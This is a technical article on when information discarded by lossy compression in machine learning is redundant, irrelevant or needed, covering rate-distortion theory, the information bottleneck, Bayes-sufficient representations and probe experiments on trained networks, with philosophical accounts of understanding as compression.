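# Admissibility-preserving compression in machine learning: when discarded information is redundant and when it is needed

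## What counts as redundant, irrelevant or needed information

Compression replaces something large with something smaller that still serves a purpose. It is lossless if the original can be recovered exactly, as with a zip file, and lossy if some detail is permanently lost, as with a JPEG photograph. Lossy compression is common in machine learning, sometimes by design and sometimes as a side effect of training. Anyone who relies on the result needs to know whether the discarded information mattered.

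In the usual description of compression, an encoder turns an input X into a representation Z. A decoder then uses Z to produce the desired output, which might be a copy of X, a prediction of some target Y, or an answer to a question. The decoder can be a formula, a trained network or a person.

Compression in machine learning can apply to data (such as photographs), a network's activations, its weights, or a description of the network. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the layer before. Two inputs with different activations in an early layer can have the same activations in a later one. Weights are the learned numbers that determine what the network computes. Engineers compress them by removing some (pruning), storing them at lower precision (quantization), or training a smaller network to imitate the larger one (distillation). Researchers compress a description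 of a network when, for example, they summarize millions of multiplications by saying that one part of a language model handles dates.

### Measuring information in bits

In information theory, the entropy H(X) is the average uncertainty about X, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss of a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. If X is a fair coin toss, I(X;Z) is 1 bit when Z is an exact copy of X and 0 when Z is an unrelated coin toss.

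Conditional mutual information, I(Y;X|Z), measures how much X adds about Y once Z is known. For example, a second copy of the morning paper adds nothing about the news if you have read the first. Under the data processing inequality, I(Y;Z) cannot exceed I(Y;X) if Z depends on Y only through X. Sharpening a blurred photograph of a number plate may therefore make it easier to read, but it cannot restore information about the letters that the blur removed.

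Conditional mutual information is the important measure for compression because it equals the increase in the best achievable log loss when a compact version replaces the original input. Log loss, a common way of scoring predictions, is the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to the right answer. *ETC* (2026), a paper on compressing the image input to models that handle pictures and text together, describes the case where a compact Z replaces the full visual input V, with an instruction T available either way. The lowest achievable expected log loss for predicting the answer Y is H(Y|Z,T) from the compact version and H(Y|V,T) from the full one. Because Z adds no information to V, the difference is I(Y;V|Z,T). It is zero exactly when V provides no further information about Y once Z and T are known. These values assume the best possible decoder, and a real one can do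 worse even when the difference is zero.

### Redundant is not the same as irrelevant

Redundant information can be recovered by a decoder from what the encoder kept. Irrelevant information cannot be recovered, but losing it does not affect the stated target. In ordinary speech, "we only dropped what we didn't need" can mean either, but the two require different checks.

*Unifying Computing and Cognition* explains that compression is lossless if it removes only redundant information, because the original can then be restored exactly. Removing anything else makes exact restoration impossible. The book also points out that a lossy method could in principle keep all the repetition and discard everything else. Nobody would want that, but the possibility shows that knowing a method is lossy isn't enough to tell whether the lost information was worth keeping.

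Relevance depends on the task. *Distributed Learning and Inference with Compressed Images* (2020) gives the example of the letters on a number plate, which are irrelevant to a system that detects cars but essential to one that reads plates. The paper measures the loss as I(X;Y) − I(X̂;Y), where X̂ is the compressed image and Y depends on the task. When X̂ is computed from X alone, this equals I(X;Y|X̂) by the data processing argument, which is the same kind of quantity as the loss in *ETC*. The same compressed image can therefore have a different loss for a different task.

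Two small cases with fair bits show how easily the check goes wrong. In the copy case, X1 is a fair bit, and X2 and Y are both equal to it. We can discard either X1 or X2 because the other still determines Y, but we can't discard both. In the XOR ("exclusive or") case, X1 and X2 are independent fair bits, and Y is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. X1 alone gives no information about Y, but it determines Y once X2 is known, so I(Y;X1|X2) = 1 bit.

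| Information about Y | Copy | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| from X1 alone | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| added by X1 once X2 is known | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| from X1 and X2 together | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Suppose an engineer ranks the parts of a system by importance, scoring each part alone. In the copy case, the scores add up to 2 bits for a 1-bit target, and in the XOR case, both bits score zero and look irrelevant. Removing each part in turn while leaving the others in place makes the opposite mistakes. Both copies seem unnecessary, and an engineer who deletes both loses Y completely, while each XOR bit is credited with all the information about Y.

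Under the chain rule, I(Y;X1,X2) = I(Y;X2) + I(Y;X1|X2), the parts' contributions add up to the total information about Y, but each part's share depends on the order in which the parts are counted. For compression, the relevant quantity is how much information all the removed parts together would add to what remains. This is well defined for a single proposed deletion, but searching every possible deletion is much harder, since a system with only 20 parts has more than a million subsets. Scores for individual parts take little compute, so they are useful for suggesting what to cut, but that doesn't make them reliable for judging the cut afterwards.

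Redundant information can still be needed. If X1 sometimes gets corrupted in storage, a second copy of it is a backup, and deleting that copy may violate a requirement to predict Y reliably.

### A working definition of admissible loss

"Admissibility-preserving compression" is not an established term. *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding* (Furutanpey and Bunte, 2026) uses the closest published term, "admissible information loss", to discuss codecs, the paired encoders and decoders that compress and reconstruct images and other signals. As a working definition, a loss is admissible when every requirement in a stated task scope can still be met without the discarded information. The task scope lists the predictions the representation must support, how to score errors, how much error is tolerable, and which decoders may read the representation.

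Furutanpey and Bunte also consider what the encoder observes, since no decoder can restore a distinction that never reached the encoder. They use this idea to argue against the familiar division of the field into coding for machines and coding for humans, because the type of receiver does not by itself determine what information can be discarded. A machine task can need more bits than a restricted human decision, because prediction models can exploit distinctions that people cannot reliably see. In one of their demonstrations, an image classifier's original decisions stay the same even though the chestnut wing patch that distinguishes two bird species fades from the reconstructed picture.

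Task-oriented compression builds a similar idea into the training objective. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) describes it as minimizing a combination of the rate, meaning the bits kept, and a distortion that depends on how well the decoder performs the downstream task, with the information bottleneck as arguably the earliest example. The objective trades bits against errors, but somebody has to decide separately how many errors are acceptable.

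Compression can be admissible even when it discards information that is neither redundant nor irrelevant. A thermostat that must hold a room within one degree can do without the second decimal of the temperature, even though that decimal is relevant to the exact temperature and no decoder can recover it. The loss is acceptable because of the tolerance, and a strict enough tolerance would make the same representation inadmissible.

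The clause about decoders is needed because mutual information measures what a decoder with no computational limits could extract. Take the two independent bits again and store them as A = X1 XOR X2 and B = X2. This encoding still holds 2 bits about the input, since A XOR B gives back X1. But a decoder that can only compare a weighted sum of A and B with a threshold will get X1 right in at most three of the four equally likely cases. The same decoder would always get X1 right from the original pair, which also holds 2 bits.

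### What understanding could add to performance

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) helps explain what a compressed system might still lack if it passes every test in its task scope. It compares two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP is a table of observations. EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's formula, half of g times the time squared, and ignores air resistance. On a particular test, the table gets 83% right and the formula 76%. Yet many people would say that the formula captures something about falling that the table lacks. The formula also gives a distance for times that have no entry in the table, which supports their view.

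Philosophers disagree about how to interpret this. On an ability-based account, understanding means performing well across a suitable range of cases, so the table fails because the range was too narrow. A model-based account instead requires the right internal structure and treats performance only as evidence of it. Chen and colleagues don't choose between the accounts, but they note a difficulty for each. A system might have the right structure without it affecting what the system does, and good results on a finite test can't establish how far an ability extends.

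The definition of admissible loss fits the ability-based account well. Anyone who wants more than a table can add new questions about the same structure to the task scope: times outside the recorded range, a different planet, a change in the force. A representation that discards the quadratic relationship will then fail. The definition fits a model-based account less well, because it gives the same verdict on any two systems that answer every permitted question alike, whatever their internal structure. This may matter less than it sounds to somebody designing tests, who can look for questions that the two systems answer differently and so expose the difference in structure.

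How well people understand a model is separate from how well the model captures its domain. A network could transfer very well to new cases while nobody knows how it works. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) call this combination of high predictive power and illegible complexity "opaque understanding". They offer a social explanation. People need to show others, often in a short conversation, that they can be relied on, and they need to teach what they know through the narrow channel of speech and writing. Both needs favor a few principles that a person can state. Training for predictive accuracy alone includes neither pressure, so nothing in it favors a form that people can follow. This is a philosophical hypothesis, not an experimental result, but it gives a plausible reason why a machine can compress well without producing anything readable.

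A reader can be satisfied with a short explanation of a network and still predict the network's behavior badly. So when we compress a description of a model, the reader is the decoder, and the target is what the model will do.

### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, draws the tightest link between the two ideas by holding that understanding is a kind of compression. On his definition, one person understands an object better than another, in a given context, to the extent that she has a representation of it, and a process for unpacking that representation, that can generate more of the kind of information useful in that context from an accurate and shorter description. He measures length with the minimum description length principle, which adds the length of a general hypothesis to the length of the data when encoded using that hypothesis.

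His best example is a fellow student who memorized an entire soundness proof for a system of logic so that he could write it out quickly in an exam. If the student had forgotten even a trivial step in the middle, he would have been stuck. A seasoned logician memorizes less but can produce more, because she remembers the rules of the system and the strategy of the proof and works out the rest.

The parts of this account correspond closely to the engineering terms. The representation is Z, the process is a decoder, and "useful in that context" is the task scope. The account depends on scope in the same way, as Wilkenfeld concedes in a footnote about 22 data points that roughly follow a quadratic curve. A tenth-degree polynomial can be a shorter record of those points than the quadratic plus a list of 22 errors. He accepts that the polynomial gives more understanding to somebody who cares only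 about these data. The quadratic gives more understanding once the aim is to predict further data.

One objection to Wilkenfeld's account is that plenty of compression teaches nobody anything. Kepler compressed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary records into three laws. Queloz and Beckmann contrast him with an ingenious stenographer who rewrites the same records in shorthand, which shortens them but does not advance astronomy. Wilkenfeld accepts that not every compression counts. For example, it would not help to notice a run of similar symbols in a proof and memorize the rest by brute force. He replies that his account concerns people, who hardly ever compress in that way.

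That reply works for people but helps little with networks. It excluded bad compressions by considering only human minds, and that restriction doesn't apply to a trained network. Queloz and Beckmann avoid the problem by denying that understanding is the same thing as compression. On their view, understanding a domain means having a mental model of how its parts relate. A person doesn't need to store separately what she can predict from the model, so compression is a by-product of understanding, or its "shadow", as they call it. If they are right, a high compression ratio suggests that a system has picked up some structure, but this still needs checking against new cases.

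### Leaving out what makes no difference

In the philosophy of science, Strevens (2011) argues in *Depth* that a good causal explanation includes only the factors that make a difference to whether the phenomenon occurs, and can omit details that affect only how it occurs. For example, the standard explanation of Boyle's law, which says that the pressure of a gas is inversely proportional to its volume, treats molecules as infinitely small and never colliding. Real molecules do collide, but collisions make no difference to whether the gas obeys the law. Omitting them also shows the reader that they make no difference.

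The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes a procedure for removing unneeded information from an explanation, using a broken window as an example. The procedure starts with premises from physics that entail the breaking and follow the causal route to it. It then deletes premises or replaces them with weaker ones for as long as the resulting set still entails that the window broke. The exact pattern of the cracks is left out because the question was only whether the window broke.

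Which information an explanation needs depends on the question it answers. In Wilkenfeld's example, the facts that make a difference to why Rasputin died are not the same as those that make a difference to why he died in the way that he did. As in the copy case, if two rocks hit the window together and each was enough to break it, the explanation can omit either rock but not both.

Strevens also has to limit how far an explanation can be weakened, or "a rock hit it or a sonic boom did" would count as an improvement. He requires the remaining possibilities to be close neighbors from the point of view of fundamental physics. Critics find this requirement hard to apply. It also implies that explanations using the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe predators and prey of very different kinds, are not very deep when they stand alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Angela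 Potochnik's objection that the scientists who use the equations seem quite happy with them. A formula for counting bits can't settle this disagreement, which is over how much physical detail a general explanation can omit and still be deep.

### Keeping the relations between parts

Counting facts also leaves out the connections between them, which understanding seems to need. In Georgi Gardiner's thought experiment, two robots have the same propositional information about a topic. Alpha stores it as a list, and Beta stores it with explicit links between the items. Gardiner argues that Beta is better off, and that Alpha cannot catch up by adding sentences about the links, because each new sentence is another item that must be linked to the rest.

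Morales Carbonell (2023), in *Compressing Graphs*, addresses this without rejecting compression. He proposes that understanding combines content in the form of a graph, a set of points joined by lines, with the ability to process and manipulate that graph. The graph can be compressed. He intends his proposal to be combined with Wilkenfeld's account, and it seems to provide the reason the stenographer lacked for caring which regularities a short description preserves.

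Whether Alpha has lost anything depends on the decoder. If the links follow from the listed facts, a sufficiently powerful reasoner could rebuild them, so they were redundant for that reasoner. A person with only an hour could not, so for that person the links are effectively lost. If the links don't follow from the facts, the two robots never had the same information.

Morales Carbonell separates compression in general from summarizing, which keeps only the features of interest and so depends on the task. He also raises a problem for any measure of loss. Measuring how much of the world a representation leaves out requires a complete representation to compare it with, and in general nobody has one, so we can only compare a representation with a fuller one.

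One of his examples is a graph with four points, a, b, c and d, and four lines: a–b, b–c, a–c and c–d. A shorter description says that every point is joined to every other, except that there is no line a–d and no line b–d. This description loses no information. Removing the two exceptions shortens it further, and it still correctly implies that a path exists between any two points. But it gives the wrong result if c is removed, because d is then cut off from a and b in the real graph but remains joined to them in the summary.

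## Theory for a single prediction task

When a representation has to support only one kind of prediction, we can calculate the fewest bits it needs. The calculation requires a penalty for every possible mistake, and the hard part is deciding what should determine those penalties.

### Shannon's rate-distortion function

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, treated lossy compression as a trade between the rate, counted in bits per sample, and the distortion. The distortion d(x, x̂) is the penalty when the decoder produces x̂ and the truth was x. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the lowest rate that keeps the average distortion at or below D:

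R(D) = min I(X;X̂), over every encoding whose average distortion is at most D.

The encodings include random ones. No compression scheme with distortion at most D can have a rate below R(D), but schemes that encode long blocks of samples together can come as close to R(D) as we like.

For a series of fair coin tosses, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, D is the error rate. Once we know the decoder's answer, the only thing left to learn about the toss is whether that answer is wrong. Learning this gives h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1−D) log₂(1−D) bits, so the answer must have supplied at least 1 − h(D) of the original 1 bit. An encoding that flips each toss with probability D supplies exactly that much. So R(D) = 1 − h(D) for error rates up to one half, and at a 10% error rate the minimum rate is 0.53 bits per toss.

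The obvious scheme needs more than this, 0.8 bits per toss. It stores 80% of the tosses and guesses the rest, and half the guesses are wrong, which gives the same 10% error rate. To do better, the encoder and decoder share a long list of possible sequences, and the encoder stores the list number of the sequence closest to the real one. Allowing the first few errors saves the most bits. Accepting a 1% error rate saves 0.08 bits per toss compared with perfect recall, while going from 10% to 11% saves only 0.03.

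All of these numbers depend on the penalty. If the decoder may instead answer "don't know" at a penalty of 1, and a wrong answer carries an infinite penalty, then R(D) = 1 − D for the same coin, and a distortion of 0.1 takes 0.9 bits.

The penalty also determines which bits to keep. With the two independent fair bits from the XOR case, the best error-free encoding is X1 itself if only mistakes about X1 count, and X1 XOR X2 if only mistakes about the XOR count. Both encodings compress the same data to 1 bit, but they are statistically independent, so each is useless for the other purpose.

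### Letting the target supply the penalty

Shannon's theory leaves the choice of penalty to the user. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, pointed out that an arbitrary choice of penalty is an arbitrary choice of features. In one of their examples, a transcript of speech keeps every word but contains orders of magnitude less information than the sound wave. Nobody can write down a penalty on sound waves that ignores everything except the words, because we know only partly which components of the sound human hearing picks up. But we often have a second variable recorded alongside the sound wave, such as the transcript for speech recognition or the speaker's name for speaker identification.

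The information bottleneck uses this second variable as the target Y. It looks for a representation Z, computed from X alone, that minimizes

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

The number β says how many bits of rate we are willing to pay for one bit of information about Y.

This turns out to be a rate-distortion problem in which the target supplies the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q) is the extra log loss, on average, from predicting with probabilities q when the true ones are p. Let the penalty for representing x by z be the divergence of p(y|x), the best prediction from the input, from p(y|z), the best prediction from the representation. Its average is I(X;Y|Z), the same measure of lost information as before, which equals I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y). The encoding cannot change I(X;Y), so minimizing the bottleneck objective is the same as minimizing

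I(X;Z) + β × the average of D(p(y|x)‖p(y|z)),

which is a rate plus a weighted distortion. Tishby and colleagues did not assume this penalty at the start. They derived it from the objective. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) adds that the original choice of mutual information seems to have rested on intuition, and that the link with coding under log loss came later.

In an ordinary rate-distortion problem, the penalties are fixed before we start. Here they depend on p(y|z), which changes whenever the encoder changes. The best encoder therefore has to satisfy three equations at once:

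p(z|x) = p(z) · 2^(−β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|z))) / N(x)

p(z) = Σₓ p(x) p(z|x)

p(y|z) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(z|x) p(x) / p(z)

N(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The top equation assigns an input mostly to codewords (values of Z) whose predictions resemble its own, with some preference for codewords that are already common. The other two give how common each codeword is and what it predicts. We solve the equations by starting from a guess and applying them in turn until nothing changes. Tishby and colleagues show that this always converges, but different starting points can lead to different solutions.

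Suppose four equally likely inputs have probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 that Y = 1, and we allow two codewords, A and B. We start by sending the two low inputs to A and the two high ones to B, so that A predicts 0.25 and B predicts 0.75. The 0.4 input has a divergence of 0.08 bits from A and 0.40 bits from B. With β = 10, the top equation gives it odds of 9 to 1 in favor of A, and gives the 0.1 input odds of 6,561 to 1. The 0.6 and 0.9 inputs have the same odds in favor of B. The new assignments move A's prediction to 0.26, and after a few more rounds the 0.4 input goes to A about 89% of the time. The resulting encoder is most random for the 0.4 and 0.6 inputs, where the choice of codeword changes the divergence least.

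When 0 ≤ β < 1, the best solution puts every input in one codeword, because Z cannot carry more information about Y than about X. As β grows, the encoding becomes more detailed. Along the curve of best solutions, one more bit of rate adds 1/β bits of information about Y. In the four-input example, giving every input its own codeword instead of splitting them into low and high raises the rate from 1 bit to 2 and adds 0.09 bits about Y. This improves the objective only if β is above about 11. The equations do not determine whether β should be that high.

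These iterations become impractical for high-dimensional inputs such as images. Researchers instead train neural networks with the bottleneck objective as the loss (Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2019, *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*).

### The link to minimal sufficient statistics

Statisticians had an older version of the same idea that allows no loss of relevant information. If we toss a coin of unknown bias 100 times, the number of heads is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains everything the tosses reveal about the bias. The order of the tosses adds nothing. The number of heads is also minimal, meaning that we can compute it from any other sufficient statistic. Minimality matters because the full list of tosses is also sufficient but compresses nothing.

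*A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) formulates the search for a minimal sufficient statistic as minimizing I(X;Z) subject to I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). The information bottleneck replaces this constraint with a penalty for losing information about Y. One reason, given in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), is that the size of a sufficient statistic depends on the sample size for distributions outside the exponential family, a class that includes coin tosses and bell curves.

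For a prediction task, the strict version merges two inputs only when they give exactly the same probabilities for Y. No two of our four inputs do, so it keeps both bits. Two photographs would hardly ever give exactly the same probabilities either, so the strict version would barely compress them.

According to *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019), the theorem connecting the bottleneck with minimal sufficient statistics holds in only one direction when X is continuous. For networks with continuous inputs, the theorem can therefore motivate the bottleneck objective, but minimizing that objective has no formal connection to finding a minimal sufficient statistic.

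### When the input determines the label

So far, Y has been partly random even when X is known. In many classification tasks X determines Y, because every picture belongs to exactly one class. Even where human labelers would disagree, a training set usually contains each picture once, with one label, so within the data the label is a function of the picture. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) showed that the bottleneck method has problems in this case.

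I(Z;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Z) or H(Y), the entropy of the label. When the input determines the label, the best encodings reach the lower of these two limits, so the maximum I(Z;Y) rises with slope 1 as the rate I(X;Z) increases, until it reaches H(Y), and then stays flat. With noisy labels, as *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) explains, the curve bends everywhere, so each β selects the one point where the slope is 1/β. When the input determines the label, any β above 1 gives the corner where Z is a copy of the label, any β below 1 gives an empty representation, and at β = 1 every point on the sloped line is equally good. Adjusting β therefore cannot select a moderate amount of compression.

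Some points on that line are very poor summaries. For example, with ten equally common handwritten digits, H(Y) is 3.32 bits. Suppose an encoder identifies the digit perfectly, then tosses a fair coin to decide whether to send the digit or a blank. Its representation contains 1.66 bits about the image, all of them about the label, and no encoder could keep more information about the label at that rate. The summary is still poor, because the encoder identified every digit and then deleted half the answers at random. Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that for any interesting representation on the curve, an encoder of this kind exactly matches it on both of the bottleneck's measurements, the rate and the information about the label.

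When labels are certain, the bottleneck also doesn't favor merging similar classes over dissimilar ones. Suppose a system has too few codewords for the thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. If the classes are equally common, merging border collies with teapots and golden retrievers with coffeepots scores just as well as merging collies with retrievers and teapots with coffeepots. This is because the bottleneck measures similarity through overlap in the predictions p(y|x), and inputs with certain, different labels have no overlap. If labelers sometimes confused the two breeds, their predictions would overlap, and merging them would score better than merging either breed with teapots.

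Kolchinsky and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using a network with a two-unit bottleneck layer and added noise. Varying β in the ordinary objective produced only three kinds of result: the network retained roughly 8 nats (11.5 bits) of information about the image, kept one compact cluster per digit, or collapsed everything into a single cluster. The switch to a single cluster did not occur at the β the theory predicts, which they attributed to practical details of the optimization.

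Their fix is to maximize I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)². Here β weights the penalty on the rate, so a larger β means more compression. Because the rate is squared, each extra bit adds a larger penalty than the last. On the straight part of the curve, each extra bit of rate adds one bit of information about the label, so the best rate is 1/(2β). Each β now gives one point on the curve. On MNIST this produced ten clusters at β = 0.05, six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2. Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues extended the fix to a family of convex penalties on the rate. Where the shape of the curve is known, they can calculate which β gives a chosen rate instead of training the network repeatedly to find it.

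The repair controls how much information the encoder keeps, but not which information. In the three-cluster result, 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight digits shared the third. Other runs with the same β grouped the digits differently. There are 45 ways to pick the two digits that get their own clusters, and if all digits are equally common, all 45 have the same rate and the same information about the label. Kolchinsky and colleagues conclude that choosing sensibly among them requires a measure of similarity between classes, which is the kind of penalty the bottleneck was supposed to make unnecessary.

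They prove that the same problems persist approximately when labels are nearly deterministic. They also show that the layers of a network with no errors can differ in how much they compress the input but not in how much information they keep about the label, which bears on the dispute over whether networks compress during training. These results matter little to someone who wants only the corner of the curve, the smallest representation that still determines the label, because the ordinary objective finds that point over a wide range of β.

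### What a particular loss needs

The bottleneck scores representations by information about Y, which amounts to scoring predictions by log loss. Many systems only have to make a decision, which can require much less information. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) defines sufficiency in terms of that decision. A Bayes action for a given input is an answer with the lowest expected loss under the true probabilities. A representation is Bayes-sufficient if some function of it gives a Bayes action for every input, except for a set of inputs with probability zero. The definition fixes both the data distribution and the loss, and changing either can change whether a representation is Bayes-sufficient.

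When every input has a single best action, we can group inputs by that action. Sevetlidis calls this grouping the Bayes quotient. A representation is Bayes-sufficient exactly when it never merges inputs from different groups. It may still split a group, which keeps information the task doesn't need. It is Bayes-minimal if it keeps only the group each input belongs to.

| Loss | What the decoder must report | When two inputs can share a codeword |
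|---|---|---|
| Zero-one loss (right or wrong class) | The most probable class | Same most probable class |
| Squared loss | The average of Y given the input | Same average |
| Brier loss, for a yes/no target | The probability of "yes" | Same probability |
| Log loss, with finitely many labels | The probability of every label | Same probability for every label |
| Any strictly proper scoring rule | The whole distribution of Y given the input | Same distribution |

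The Brier loss is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. A strictly proper scoring rule is any loss whose expected value is lowest only when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. Other losses can require other quantities, such as a median of the outcome's distribution for absolute error.

When several actions tie for best, there may be no single minimal grouping of inputs. If actions a and b are equally good for one input and only a is best for another, a representation can merge the two inputs and use a for both. Now suppose the best actions for three inputs are a or b, b or c, and a or c. Any two of these inputs can share a codeword, but all three can't because no action is best for all of them. This leaves three equally coarse ways to merge the inputs.

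### The four inputs under different losses

We can compare several ways of encoding the four inputs. If the encoding keeps all four separate, the best classifier predicts 0 for the inputs at 0.1 and 0.4 and predicts 1 for the others. It is wrong 10% of the time on the two clear inputs and 40% on the two close ones, so its overall error rate is 25%. The average log loss is 0.72 bits.

| Encoding | Rate | Classification error | Added log loss |
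|---|---|---|---|
| All four separate | 2 bits | 25% | 0 |
| {0.1, 0.4} and {0.6, 0.9} | 1 bit | 25% | 0.09 bits |
| {0.1}, {0.4, 0.6} and {0.9} | 1.5 bits | 30% | 0.01 bits |
| {0.1, 0.9} and {0.4, 0.6} | 1 bit | 50% | 0.28 bits |

Merging inputs by predicted class halves the rate and leaves the error rate at 25%. This compression is Bayes-sufficient and Bayes-minimal for classification. But the predicted probability for each codeword is now the average for its two inputs, 0.25 or 0.75. This raises the log loss from 0.72 to 0.81 bits, so the discarded information is needed for forecasting probabilities.

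Merging the two middle inputs has the opposite effect. Log loss increases only slightly, because 0.4 and 0.6 are both close to 0.5. But the two inputs require different predictions, so the error rate rises to 30%. This encoding contains more information about Y than the predicted-class encoding but is worse at classification. A high I(Z;Y) therefore doesn't show that a representation supports a particular decision, even though keeping all the information about Y would support every decision.

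The information needed also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Suppose Y = 1 means that a patient has a disease, and missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm. The doctor should now treat anyone whose probability is above 0.2, which puts the 0.1 patients in one group and everybody else in the other. This grouping needs only 0.81 bits, but it can't be recovered from the 1-bit encoding by predicted class, which merges 0.1 with 0.4. A doctor who had to rely on that encoding would treat everybody, and the average loss would rise from the equivalent of 0.375 false alarms per patient to 0.5. Neither grouping is a finer version of the other, so supporting both decisions takes three groups and 1.5 bits, which is a simple example of a multi-task rate.

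Bayes sufficiency is also all or nothing, and Sevetlidis leaves approximate versions to future work. Shannon's function partly covers them if we define distortion as the expected loss above the best achievable. When every input has one best action, the rate at zero distortion is the entropy of that action, which is 1 bit for classifying our four inputs. If we allow a 30% error rate instead of 25%, the minimum rate falls to about 0.42 bits. The best encoding at that rate gives the wrong class to the 0.4 and 0.6 inputs about 32% of the time and to the 0.1 and 0.9 inputs less than 5% of the time, because mistakes on close calls add less to the expected loss. The encoding that merged the two middle inputs has the same 30% error rate but uses 1.5 bits. It keeps the two unclear inputs separate from the clear ones, a distinction that a classifier doesn't need.

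### What trained networks kept

Training by itself doesn't tend to find the minimal grouping. Sevetlidis built a synthetic task in which a sign S determines the more likely class and a level T, with five values, sets how likely it is, from 55% to 95%. Naming the class needs only S, while stating the probability needs both. Sevetlidis trained encoders on noisy continuous inputs, froze them, and trained probes, small models that predict a variable from the encoder's activations. When encoders were trained to name the class through a tight bottleneck, the probes recovered S every time but T only at chance, 20%. With a wider encoder trained on the same task, accuracy on T rose to 31%. Wide encoders trained on probabilities reached 48%. A wide random encoder gave 35%, more than the wide one trained on classes, so class training seems to have removed some information about T that a random mixing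 of the inputs preserves.

Extra information can slightly worsen predictions even when a perfect decoder would ignore it. In a version with hand-made representations, Sevetlidis added an irrelevant variable with seven values to the pair S and T. The best possible log loss stayed the same, but after 10,000 training examples the actual loss was slightly higher, at 0.5073 nats compared with 0.5043, because the decoder had to estimate probabilities for 70 combinations instead of 10.

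For a test on real photographs, Sevetlidis used iNaturalist, a collection of pictures of living things labelled by species. Each species belongs to one genus and each genus to one family, so a species label determines the other two. The selected subset had 277 species in 106 genera and 40 families, with 30 training and 10 test pictures per species. Sevetlidis started from ResNet-18, an image network already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further to name either families, genera or species. The final representation had 512 numbers in the wide versions and 64 in the narrow ones. Linear probes then tried to read all three labels from each frozen network, with these average test accuracies over five runs:

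| Network | Family | Genus | Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on families, narrow | 82.3% | 51.7% | 31.5% |
| Trained on families, wide | 78.9% | 61.8% | 42.9% |
| Trained on genera, wide | 77.2% | 69.9% | 49.1% |
| Trained on species, narrow | 76.9% | 66.6% | 51.5% |
| Trained on species, wide | 78.1% | 67.7% | 54.2% |
| ImageNet training only | 74.6% | 62.4% | 46.2% |
| Random, wide | 20.3% | 9.3% | 4.9% |

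Species training made species easier to read, as the theory suggests. The wide network trained on families kept much species information that its task didn't require, and the narrow one kept less while doing slightly better on families. The original ImageNet network's species accuracy was 46.2%, so training on families made species harder to read in both versions. The narrow version's 31.5% is still far above chance, which is below 1% for 277 species. Probes trained on shuffled species labels stayed below 0.5%, so the probes weren't producing the result.

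Some of the species accuracy could come from knowing the family. To check this, Sevetlidis gave the probe the correct family and restricted its choices to the species within it. The wide species network scored 62.5%, the wide family network 49.8% and the narrow family network 36.6%. With about seven species per family on average, the differences between the networks seem to involve distinctions within families.

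The experiment fits the theory less well when going from species to families. Perfect probabilities for species would determine perfect probabilities for families, so a species representation should work for both tasks. Yet the family probe did worse on both species networks than on the narrow family network. Adding up the predicted species probabilities within each family raised the wide species network's family score from 78.1% to 81.4%, which closes most of the gap. The network therefore contained much of the family information that had seemed to be missing, but the direct probe had not learned how to use it from the available pictures.

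This makes the low scores harder to interpret than the high ones, because a linear probe, like the weighted-sum decoder in the XOR example, can miss information that is still there. The narrow family network's score of 31.5% shows that it kept at least that much usable information about species, but a stronger probe might find more. The true Bayes quotient for these photographs is also unknown, so Sevetlidis presents the taxonomy as an analogue of the theory, not a direct test of it.

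## Several tasks and limited decoders: theorems and codec experiments

The smallest encoding for one prediction task can be useless for another, and no lossy encoding serves every possible task. If an encoder gives two inputs, x and x′, the same codeword, no decoder can tell which one was encoded. With a random encoder, even if the two inputs share a codeword only some of the time, no decoder can always tell them apart.

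If the target Y is the input X itself, the loss I(Y;X|Z) equals H(X|Z), the uncertainty in bits that remains about the input once we know the representation Z. The loss is zero only if the compression is lossless.

Merging x and x′ may do little damage. If each occurs once in a million inputs, merging them adds at most one error per million inputs to any yes/no question. But anyone who calls a lossy encoding safe has ruled out some tasks, explicitly or implicitly.

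### Ranking representations for every loss

In 1953 the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of data about a target Y is at least as good as another for every decision. His ordering ranks source A at least as high as source B if someone who has only A can process it, perhaps adding random noise, to produce an imitation of B with the same statistical relationship to Y. He proved that this is possible exactly when A allows an expected loss at least as low as B does under every loss function. One direction is easy to prove, since whoever has A can imitate B and then act as B's owner would. It is harder to prove that if A is at least as good as B under every loss function, then someone with A can imitate B.

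A compressed version Z never ranks above its input X, because anyone with X can compute Z. Furutanpey and Bunte use the case where the two rank equally. If X adds nothing about Y once we know Z, then X and Z give the same probabilities for Y, so either one allows an optimal prediction under any loss.

Often neither of two representations ranks above the other. With the four inputs from the previous section, grouping by predicted class is better for classification, while separating the 0.1 input from the rest is better for the doctor deciding whom to treat.

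Blackwell's ordering keeps Y fixed and varies the loss. The universal-task argument also varies Y, so it rules out all lossy compression unless we limit the targets.

### Limiting the tasks to those that ignore a transformation

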